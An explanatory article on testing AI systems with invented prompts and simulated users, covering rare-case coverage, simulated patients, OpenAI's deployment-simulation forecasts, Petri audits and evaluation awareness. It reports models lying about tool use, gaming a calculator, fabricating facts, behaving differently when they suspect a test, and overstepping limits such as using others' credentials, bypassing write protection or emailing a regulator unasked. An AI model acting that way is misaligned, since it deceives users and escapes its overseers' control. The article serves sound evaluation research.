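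Some requests are hard because few people make them, such as a question about two medicines that doctors seldom prescribe together. A developer can list rare topics from sources independent of the generator, such as complaints, helpline records and incident reports, and search the prompts for each one. The developer can also check whether new topics keep appearing as the set grows, as they do in real traffic. If the second 5,000 prompts add hardly any topics that the first 5,000 lacked, the generator has probably run out of new ones.

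People in danger or distress are harder to search for because many of them don't say so. OpenAI warns that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. A set may contain dozens of prompts that mention suicide and still leave these people out. The sign is that every simulated user in danger says so outright, and none reveals it unintentionally while asking about something else.

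A generator with little information about a group's language or circumstances can still write prompts meant to come from its members. These tend to read like everyone else's requests with a few local words added, so a keyword search will count the group as represented. Members of the group can judge better, because they can say whether the prompts mention problems they recognise. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes an attempt to include such people. Its six personas in crisis were written for a setting that includes English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, with family backgrounds and crises adapted to Singapore.

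If the system can answer every request in the set as written, the set has no vague or mistaken requests. In the Warsaw study, nearly half of the students' questions had no single source that answered them, and the generator wrote none of that kind. In conversations, a sign that vague requests are missing is that users supply every detail at the start, which Zhou and colleagues found simulated customers tend to do. A developer can also count the prompts that rest on a false belief the system should correct, such as the belief that a deadline is still ahead when it has passed.

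### How many prompts it takes to find one

Suppose that a share *p* of requests are of a certain kind, and a developer draws *n* requests independently. Each draw misses the kind with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When *p* is small, $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So it takes about 3/*p* draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

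In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a problem such as psychosis or mania, according to heise's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*. A developer would need all of a week's messages from about 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person, or about 30,000 messages to have the same chance of including at least one such message. With 1,000 users the chance is about 50%, and with 1,000 messages it is about 10%.

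One case doesn't reveal how often the system fails. To expect 100 of these messages, the developer would have to draw a million.

A developer can also use the formula to judge whether an absence is meaningful. If a generator produced such people at the real rate, 10,000 independent simulated users would include about seven of them, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 1,100. A developer who finds none can conclude that the generator produces them too rarely. Finding none among 1,000 is weak evidence, because that would happen half the time even at the real rate.

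For invented prompts, *p* must be the probability that the generator writes the case, which can be very different from the case's share of real requests. If the generator never writes the case, *p* is 0, no matter how large the set is.

The formula also fails if the draws aren't independent. If a case has a probability of 0.1%, 3,000 independent prompts have a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 originals with 30 rewordings each, the developer has made only 100 draws, and the chance is under 10%.

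A generator may also write the case often but always the same way. If every simulated person in distress writes a fluent paragraph and asks for a helpline number, the thousandth example adds almost nothing to the first. The developer then has to apply the formula to each version separately, and the probability of generating a person who only hints at the danger may still be 0.

### Range and proportion

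A set of simulated users can be built to include every kind of user or to match how often each kind occurs. Matching the frequencies is better for predicting how many failures will occur next month, while including every kind is better for discovering which users the system fails.

The persona generators that Paglieri and colleagues evolved are meant to span the range. The search works as follows:

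1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes 50 questionnaires. Each has a setting, two or three dimensions on which people might differ, and questions with five-point answers. The team keeps ten for the final test.
2. A program has a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, place 25 people at various points along these dimensions and then expand each into a full persona.
3. Gemma answers the questions as each persona. The average answers on the dimensions turn the persona into a point in space.
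4. Six measures score how widely and evenly the 25 points are spread. One of them is the size of the largest empty region.
5. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for improving programs, runs 500 rounds of rewriting by Gemini and selection on each of the six measures.

Most of the best programs used a formula to space out positions along the dimensions instead of letting the language model choose them. They also described people's beliefs and everyday decision-making habits, whereas the starting program had invented childhood memories.

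To see whether this variety resembled human variety, the team compared 100 personas' answers with those of 1,000 real people on a Big Five personality questionnaire that the search had not used. The personas covered 62.9% of the range of human answers, compared with 51.5% for a sample from Nemotron-Personas. A separate group of people covered 91.1%, so the best generator's coverage was roughly two thirds of theirs. Almost all of its personas (98%) gave answers within the human range. Their answers were also distributed more like the human ones than those of Nemotron-Personas, which clustered around agreeable, typical people.

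Personality scores are weak evidence of what simulated users would request. Every persona answers the same questionnaire, and two personas with opposite scores could still type the same well-formed question.

The study's closest measure of requests is a test in which 25 personas reacted to a product's default plan, such as a relocation assistant's plan for a move to London. The evolved personas raised 78.9% of the problems on a list, including deposits that fall due before the first salary. Nemotron's American personas raised 53.5%. But the list contained only problems that at least one of the compared methods had raised, so problems that no simulated user thought of didn't lower any method's score. The personas were also reacting to a plan, so the test doesn't show what they would have asked the assistant unprompted.

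Models can give varied answers without demographic labels. Wang and colleagues, who showed that models flatten identity groups, also tested ways to widen the range of answers to three open questions, one of them about technology in therapy. They assigned four models a race, gender, age or disability, or a personality type, political leaning, star sign or short random biography. No model needed the demographic labels to reach its widest range, and the random biographies usually did best. One measure overstated the variety that the biographies produced, because the answers often repeated details from them. The team compared the models' answers across prompts, but not with answers from people. The result can help developers who want varied text, but varied text can still omit the cases that real users bring.

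### Users who are too careful or too positive

A generator can include the right people and still make them behave too sensibly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, turned 15 studies of human behaviour into 30 tests and ran them on 12 models. The models averaged between 50 and 64 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the human results.

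In one test, 759 simulated people said how often they shred or burn personal documents. When the personas described attitudes specific to the test, 754 chose the highest answer, and only one mentioned not having the equipment. When the personas described attitudes to privacy in general, 461 chose the highest answer and 125 mentioned practical obstacles, such as having no shredder. Making the personas more relevant to the question made their behaviour closer to ideal.

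Simulated people also applied rules regardless of the situation. Human participants disclosed more when a website showed a link to its privacy policy. With the general privacy personas, at least 99 out of 100 simulated people gave false information whether or not the link was there. Personas written for the test did respond to the link, so they did better on behaviour than the general personas, although they had done worse on attitudes.

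Even a high behaviour score is weak evidence of realism. The formula gives more points for a larger effect in the expected direction but doesn't account for the size of the effect in people, so a simulation can score higher by producing a larger effect than people show.

An assistant needs to be tested on people who paste a bank password into the chat or open an attachment before asking about it. The team didn't have models write requests, but users who follow security rules this strictly seem unlikely to send such messages.

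Simulated people can also be too positive. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, had seven models answer questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh as members of particular groups, such as Buddhists or supporters of one of the two main parties. People from these groups answered the same questions. On a nine-point scale of how happy a text's words are, the models' answers averaged 5.99 and the people's averaged 5.60. The models used "harmony" and "freedom" more often than the people did, and "violence" and "corruption" less often.

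Annotators judged about 87% of the human answers to be complete, but only 61.7% of those from the best model, GPT-5. The weakest model, AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, scored 25% when playing a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party and 26.7% when playing a Buddhist, while no group of people scored below 75%. Complete answers aren't necessarily typical, and the questionnaire had only 100 questions, so the difference in tone is more relevant to prompt sets. A generator with this bias might write a question about land rights but leave out the violence that led someone to ask it.

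### Simulated patients and people in distress

Researchers have compared simulated people with real ones more closely in mental health than in most other areas. *The Average Patient* (2026) uses the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Seventeen models completed it while playing patients with a stated severity, such as "moderately depressed". The study compared their answers with those of respondents to an American health survey who had the same total score, so any difference lay in the mix of symptoms.

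Real people with the same score can have very different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in everything, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate. At total scores from 15 to 24, at least 99% of simulated patients reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with roughly half of real respondents. Real people with the same total score differed from each other 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as simulated patients did.

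The study explains this with an information budget. If Π is the persona and $\hat{X}_k$ is the answer about symptom *k*, then

$$H(\hat{X}) \leq H(\Pi) + \sum_k H(\hat{X}_k \mid \Pi)$$

*H* is entropy, which measures variety in bits. Simulated patients can differ only because their personas differ or because the model gives different answers for the same persona. A persona that names one of four severities adds at most 2 bits. Variation in answers for the same persona also adds little. At a given severity, the models' answers about a single symptom had an average entropy of 0.29 to 0.73 bits, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same total scores. Over nine symptoms, that is equivalent to at most 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets, compared with about 1,300 to 12,500 for people. Most of a set of 10,000 such patients would therefore be repeats.

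People faking an injury matched the answers of injured people more closely than the models did. In an earlier experiment, 39 students who pretended to have been injured to claim money answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals. For the 17 models, the figure was at most 0.37. The groups of students were small, but the difference is large.

A lack of variety among simulated users can make a useless system look good. *The Average Patient* tested an agent that interviews patients and identifies their symptoms. When the simulated patients had symptom profiles copied from real people, the agent classified 96% to 98% of symptoms correctly, while a rule that assigns every symptom to every patient got 81% correct. When the simulated patients were given only a severity level, they had virtually every symptom, so the test couldn't distinguish the agent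 from the rule. The real profiles also restored half to two thirds of the variation between patients.

Simulated patients also recover too fast. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared two patient simulators, each running on seven models, with human conversations about depression. The simulated patients wrote an average of 64 to 319 words per message, depending on the model and simulator, while people wrote 18. By about the third turn, the simulated patients were moving from describing their problem to reflecting on it and feeling better. More than 40% of the people were still describing theirs throughout the first 16 turns. Mental health professionals who read the simulated conversations found the less realistic ones too polished and self-aware.

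*PatientAct* (2026) reports that earlier simulated therapy clients were over-cooperative, offered little resistance and disclosed things at a uniform pace. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) similarly reports that a simulated client used to train volunteers lacked ambiguity and resistance. For medicine in general, *VeriSim* (2026) argues that idealised patients lack the communication barriers that make real consultations difficult.

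Some results are more favourable. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang, 2026) found that people struggled to tell simulated patients' replies from human ones, although the human replies varied more in emotion. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) likewise found that synthetic conversations resembled real ones in average tone and structure but differed in how emotions varied. Readers who judge simulated patients one at a time can easily miss how similar they are to each other.

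The human conversations used in these comparisons have weaknesses too. Hoang and colleagues had to use acted and crowdsourced conversations, because privacy rules protect real therapy sessions. Even real sessions might be a poor standard for how people talk to chatbots. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, notes that people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

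### Why a plausible case may not be a common one

Developers often ask people whether invented cases seem realistic. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, did this for a test of 904 scenarios in which a model comes under pressure to lie, manipulate or resist correction. A hundred people rated 100 of the scenarios, with five raters for each. The average rating for plausibility, or how likely the situation is in real use, was 3.86 out of 5.

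This rating can't be converted into a frequency. Someone might give a 4 both to a situation that arises once in a hundred conversations and to one that arises once in a million. Petrova and Burden say that some scenarios are probes, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards, and don't represent typical use.

Their overall realism score of 4.10 is an even poorer measure of how often such requests occur, because it averages plausibility with four other ratings, including how important the situation is and how clear the user's intent is. Vague requests would lose points for clarity, although real users send many of them.

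High plausibility can be a sign that hard cases are missing. When Paglieri and colleagues tested a food delivery plan, personas that consisted of just a name received the highest plausibility rating, 4.96 out of 5, but raised only 15.7% of the problems on the list.

### Adding hard cases on purpose

If hard cases are too rare to turn up by chance, the developer can oversample them, including more than their real share. Suppose a kind of request makes up 0.1% of traffic. A test of 10,000 prompts that matches real traffic would contain about ten of them. If the system fails on two of the ten, the true failure rate for this kind could be from about 3% to 56%. With 500 such prompts and 100 failures, the range shrinks to 17% to 24%, provided that the prompts are independent and resemble real ones.

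Rare cases can also involve many people. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week who indicate a suicide plan or intent.

A model asked to play a hard case may not produce one. Bentley and colleagues had models play ten users with various levels of suicide risk, and told the models how openly each user should talk about it. Clinicians then rated the 90 resulting conversations without seeing these instructions. Their ratings matched the intended level of risk 71.6% of the time, and 53 of the 59 ratings that didn't match were too low. Their ratings of openness matched the intended level, one of three, only 36.5% of the time, which is about what chance would produce. In one conversation, the model refused to play the user. Bentley and colleagues stress that a valid test has to include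 people who disclose little, because their risk is the hardest to detect.

Anyone who later wants to estimate an overall failure rate has to undo the oversampling, which is possible only with good records. The developer should write down:

- how each kind of hard case is defined, and which prompts belong to it, including those that belong to several kinds
- its estimated share of real requests or users, with the source and date, or a note that nobody knows the share
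- how many prompts the developer requested, how many the generator wrote and how many the filters removed
- the persona, source text and instruction behind each prompt, so that near-copies don't count as separate cases
- whether a reader who didn't know the instruction found the intended case in the finished prompt

The real share is usually the hardest of these to obtain. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to delusional users. Its researchers collected 40 sources, including journalism, court filings and clinical case reports, on people whose delusions had developed or grown during long chatbot conversations. They recorded each person's known vulnerabilities and the part the chatbot seemed to play, then built 30 personas from these records. The personas are therefore based on documented events, but journalists and courts mostly deal with cases that ended badly, so the sources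 can't show how common such users are. A developer could use the personas to measure how often a chatbot reinforces a delusion in conversations like these, but would need other data to estimate how many of its users are at risk.

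## Testing whether the prompts predict failures in real use

Invented requests can differ from real ones in length, topic and style without affecting how often a system fails. The most direct way to check whether the differences matter is to use the invented prompts to predict the failure rate in real use. Before release, the developer runs the new model on the prompts, grades its replies and records how often it fails. After release, the developer grades a sample of real conversations in the same way and compares the two rates. If the two rates agree, the prompts are good enough for predicting how often the model fails.

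OpenAI has run this test on ChatGPT, but with real requests instead of invented ones. The results show how accurate such predictions can be when the requests are about as representative as a developer can get.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

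1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grading model label the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
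5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations.

The simulation stops after one reply, so no simulated user is needed. In preliminary experiments, continuing for more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate, and nine the model's own conduct, such as inventing tool results.

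The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then revised them afterwards with a more realistic simulation. It froze the revised forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so they were still blind. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

The sample leaves out a good deal of traffic:

- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models
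- Temporary Chats
- OpenAI's own employees
- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- requests that other companies' software sends to OpenAI's models
- the coding tool Codex
- conversations with attached files

The forecasts and outcomes come from the same restricted traffic, so a forecast can be accurate for this sample but wrong for ChatGPT as a whole if people who opt out or attach files encounter different failures.

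### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already used a set of difficult prompts, called Challenging Prompts, when deciding whether to launch a model. Across the three launches in the comparison, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for instance, unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted a fall, but the failure rate on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

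The difficult prompts also came from real ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models responded badly to them. The result therefore shows the advantage of a representative sample over a selected one, and it doesn't compare real prompts with invented ones. An invented set that concentrates on known failures would probably have the same weakness as the difficult prompts, but the study didn't test one.

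The score of 12 to 7 also slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the set predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation leads 9 to 7. A developer also cannot know before a launch which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5. Among the 14 that changed by less, the difficult prompts got nine directions right and the simulation eight, though the direction matters less when the change is small.

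Predicting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues express the error as a factor:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{actual}}},\ \frac{r_{\text{actual}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is off by a factor of 2 if the actual rate is 5 or 20. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

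| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast from simulation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model misbehaves exactly as often as the old one. The results did not support it. To compare the forecasts, the team used a score that measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast *p* and an actual rate *r*, the score is

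$$L(p) = -r\log p - (1-r)\log(1-p)$$

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 in a one-sided test).

A few categories decided this result, because the score gives the most weight to common behaviours. The simulation underestimated fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 and calculator hacking by a factor of 21, but the first error hurt its score more relative to the simple forecast. Excluding both categories would have put the simulation ahead of the simple forecast, while excluding only lying about tools would have more than doubled its deficit.

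The simulation was more useful where the new model behaved differently from the old one. It came closer than the simple forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. If the product has a previous version, a developer who tests a set of invented prompts this way should also include the simple forecast, because a set that predicts no better than the forecast adds little to the existing records.

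### Where the largest errors came from

Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the behavior would become much rarer with GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common.

A miss like this could come from a change in what users ask or from differences between the simulation and the live product. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations from its own deployment. Write $r_{5.4\to5.2}$ for the simulated rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2's users, $r_{5.4\to5.4}$ for the simulated rate with messages from its own users, and $r_{5.4}$ for its actual rate. Then

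$$\frac{r_{5.4\to5.2}}{r_{5.4}} = \frac{r_{5.4\to5.2}}{r_{5.4\to5.4}} \times \frac{r_{5.4\to5.4}}{r_{5.4}}$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures how far the test environment differs from the live product. The largest errors came mostly from this difference. If the test environment had matched the live product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

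Over the few months between releases, changes in users' requests did fairly little harm to the forecasts. This is encouraging for developers updating an existing product, but it doesn't apply to a first release, which has no earlier conversations to draw on. Williams and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold when a model gains major new abilities, since people may then ask for different things.

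A failed forecast doesn't prove that the prompts are unrepresentative. To check for other causes, a developer can run the current model on a sample of real messages in the same test environment used for the invented prompts. If the failure rate differs from the rate in live use, something besides the prompts contributed to the forecast's error.

OpenAI used the method again for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report from July. It simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic and compared the results with the actual rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the environment error. OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the most important comparison, between forecasts and actual rates, is missing for that release.

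Real conversations can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Williams and colleagues report that a search of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence about whether the search would catch rarer ones. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

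### Using WildChat instead of recent traffic

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's recent traffic, so the team also tested predictions based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT traffic. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

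In a companion analysis of 19 categories, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that predictions for these three models were off by a factor of about three on average. They also tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and found that 95% of all predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Given the old messages, GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator about as often as it did in real use, although no model was known to do this when people wrote those messages.

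WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's, and their requests were two to three years old, yet the average error was only about 40% larger than with recent traffic. This is evidence that requests can help predict failures without closely matching those of current users. But people wrote the WildChat requests, so the result doesn't show that a model's imitations would predict failures as well.

WildChat was far worse at predicting failures connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors in these six categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme misses must account for much of that figure, because most predictions in these categories were still within a factor of 11. The weakness is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages,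 and 3% consist of a single greeting, so a model has few chances to misreport a long task.

### Rankings from Petri's invented scenarios

Petri, Anthropic's audit tool, provides the strongest evidence that invented prompts can be useful despite being unrepresentative. A researcher gives an auditing model a short instruction, such as to find out whether the model under test will help conceal fraud. The auditor then invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A third model judges the transcript. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) describes two such scenarios, one involving a shopping assistant for the dark web and the other a model facing imminent shutdown unless it harms people. Leike calls this kind of audit very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available.

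WildChat's everyday requests are nothing like this. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies each answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also appear in a chart of audit scores that Leike had published. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.973. For *n* models without ties, this is

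$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s places in the two rankings. The rankings ordered 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models the same way. Together, the two figures imply that one model moved by two places and two others by one place each, since the sum of squares is then 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results. WildChat may detect a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also determines what a model does when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as complying too readily, refusing at the wrong times or making things up. Both tests would then mostly measure general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about rare and serious misconduct. They say they don't know which explanation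 is right.

The second claim requires less to be true, and there are several reasons for caution. Newer models tended to do better on both tests, and a strong trend like this makes any two tests more likely to agree. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the chart from their release dates. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour OpenAI's other models, though using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking.

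More importantly, the comparison is between two tests, neither of which is real use. Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat with production traffic by ranking OpenAI's models separately in each category of misbehaviour, and the average correlation was only 0.57. The ranking for a particular failure can therefore be unstable even when the overall ranking is stable.

### A correct ranking can come with the wrong failure rate

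A set of prompts can rank models correctly and still badly misstate how often they fail. On OpenAI's difficult prompts for hate, GPT-5.2 failed 2.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the time. In actual use, the rates were about 0.018% and 0.039%. The difficult prompts correctly ranked GPT-5.4 as worse but overstated both rates by a factor of more than 100, which is expected because OpenAI picked prompts that cause failures.

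A hypothetical example shows when the order stays the same. Suppose one real request in 1,000 pressures a model to misbehave, but half the prompts in a test do.

| Model | Fails on ordinary requests | Fails under pressure | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 0.11% |
| B | 0.2% | 20% | 10.1% | 0.22% |
| C | 0.4% | 40% | 20.2% | 0.44% |
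| D | 0.3% | 5% | 2.65% | 0.30% |

The test ranks models A, B and C correctly because a model that does worse on ordinary requests also does worse under pressure. But it overstates their failure rates by a factor of 46. If model A wrote ten million replies a day, a developer who trusted the test would expect 505,000 failures a day, when the actual number would be about 11,000.

Model D is unusually good under pressure but mediocre otherwise. The test ranks it first, although it fails nearly three times as often as model A in real use. Adding model D moves one model by two places and two others by one place each. The same pattern appears in the comparison of WildChat and Petri, so a correlation of 0.973 among 11 models is compatible with one such case.

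With enough past data, a developer can use test scores to forecast failure rates in real use. Williams and colleagues did this for each category of the difficult prompts by fitting a curve to the scores and actual rates of three earlier models. For violence, the forecast was 12.1 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 13.7. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast of 0.7 was much too low compared with the actual rate of 11.4, partly because GPT-5.4 had not failed on any of the prompts in that category. Three models provide few points for fitting a curve, and a developer whose product has never launched has no actual rates to fit.

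Other studies show that unrealistic prompts can change the ranking too. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrote programming tasks to resemble real users' requests, which leave out much of the detail that standard tests include. The models' average success rate fell by 6.4 percentage points, and their ranking changed. The best models lost the most, so the gap between the strongest and the weakest shrank from 19.8 to 15.8 points.

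*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared human-written and generated questions for testing systems that search documents before answering. Mostly the same search settings worked best on both sets, but the best language model for writing the answers differed. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions, so one possible reason is that they favoured its own style of answer. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found this kind of bias in tests of search systems, where those built on GPT-4 did particularly well on queries that GPT-4 had written. Developers comparing models should therefore avoid using one of them to write the prompts.

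The choice of scenarios can also determine which model looks worst. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three coding models for actions beyond what the user asked. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely to get around a file's write protection, and Kimi K3 was the most likely to treat a question as an instruction to change something. Any overall ranking of these models depends on how many prompts of each kind the set contains, and only data on real use can show the right proportions.

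### When a model recognises the test

Even if their topics and proportions are right, unrealistic prompts may also lead a model to detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can distort the model's behaviour on every prompt in the set, whereas a missing group of requests distorts the average over all requests.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it:

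| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench, a test of programming | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The classification shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, while the searches of its reasoning show whether it thinks about tests or oversight unprompted. The model usually cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Persona-generated prompts may lack such signs, so these figures don't show how often a model would recognise those prompts as tests.

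Petri's scenarios are closer to invented users because a model writes the user's messages. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which each model saw one Petri transcript and one real WildChat conversation and had to pick the more realistic. Picking the Petri transcript 50% of the time would mean that a model couldn't tell the two apart. Sonnet 4.6 picked it 10% of the time, Opus 4.8 2%, GPT-5.5 1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%.

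The team then had the auditor revise each action using criticism from a copy of the tested model. The scores rose to 26%, 7%, 6% and 23%, respectively. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini misbehaved more in the realistic audits, while GPT-5.5 misbehaved less. Such opposite shifts could change how the models rank, which weakens the argument that realism doesn't matter for comparing them.

Evaluation awareness may not explain these changes, because the revisions also altered the scenarios. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to turn to. The realistic audits never combined these conditions. Sonnet tended to refuse openly harmful requests but went along with similar ones when they appeared gradually within routine work.

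Realism is easier to achieve when an audit starts from a real conversation. Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor write the user's later messages. When a judge compared each of these audits with other real sessions, it mistook the audit for the real one 42% of the time. In the same comparison, it picked the original sessions as real 43% of the time and audits that Petri invented from scratch 29% of the time. Simulated users can therefore be fairly convincing when they take over from a real person, at least for up to three exchanges, the longest these audits lasted.

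However, using real openings no longer fully prevents models from suspecting that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports running the model on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra also committed 53% fewer serious violations than Sol. The reduction was about 57% in cases where neither model mentioned being evaluated, so evaluation awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement, although a model can suspect that it is being tested without writing that down.

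The direction of the bias is also uncertain. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, or may be careless because it believes its actions have no real consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in simulated cybersecurity tests and often considered that its surroundings might be fake. The institute couldn't tell how much this suspicion affected the attacks. Leike's best guess, for Anthropic's models only, is that evaluation awareness has some effect, but a much smaller one than the progress in alignment during 2025.

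Some hard cases may be impossible to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as an implausible set of files, from awareness that comes from the task itself. A developer can correct the files, but if nobody yet uses AI models in the situation the task involves, a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the details are.

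## Correcting a set that misses people

Which correction works depends on what is wrong with the set, and the wrong correction can make an estimate worse. If the set contains the right requests in the wrong proportions, the developer can reweight them. If the requests themselves are unrealistic, the developer needs to give the generator better source material. If simulated people give answers that real people wouldn't, the developer needs some real answers to measure the difference.

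### Weights for wrong proportions

Suppose that people who write in a minority language should account for 20% of requests, but only 50 of the 1,000 prompts in a test (5%) come from them. The developer can count each of their prompts 0.20/0.05 = 4 times and each of the others 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 times. If the assistant fails on 12% of the group's prompts and 3% of the rest, the unweighted failure rate is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 3% = 3.45%, and the weighted rate is 0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 3% = 4.8%.

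Survey researchers call this post-stratification. They divide the target population into cells, such as combinations of age, sex and region, and give every item in cell *c* the weight

$$w_c = \frac{P_c}{p_c}$$

where $P_c$ is the cell's share of the target population and $p_c$ is its share of the set.

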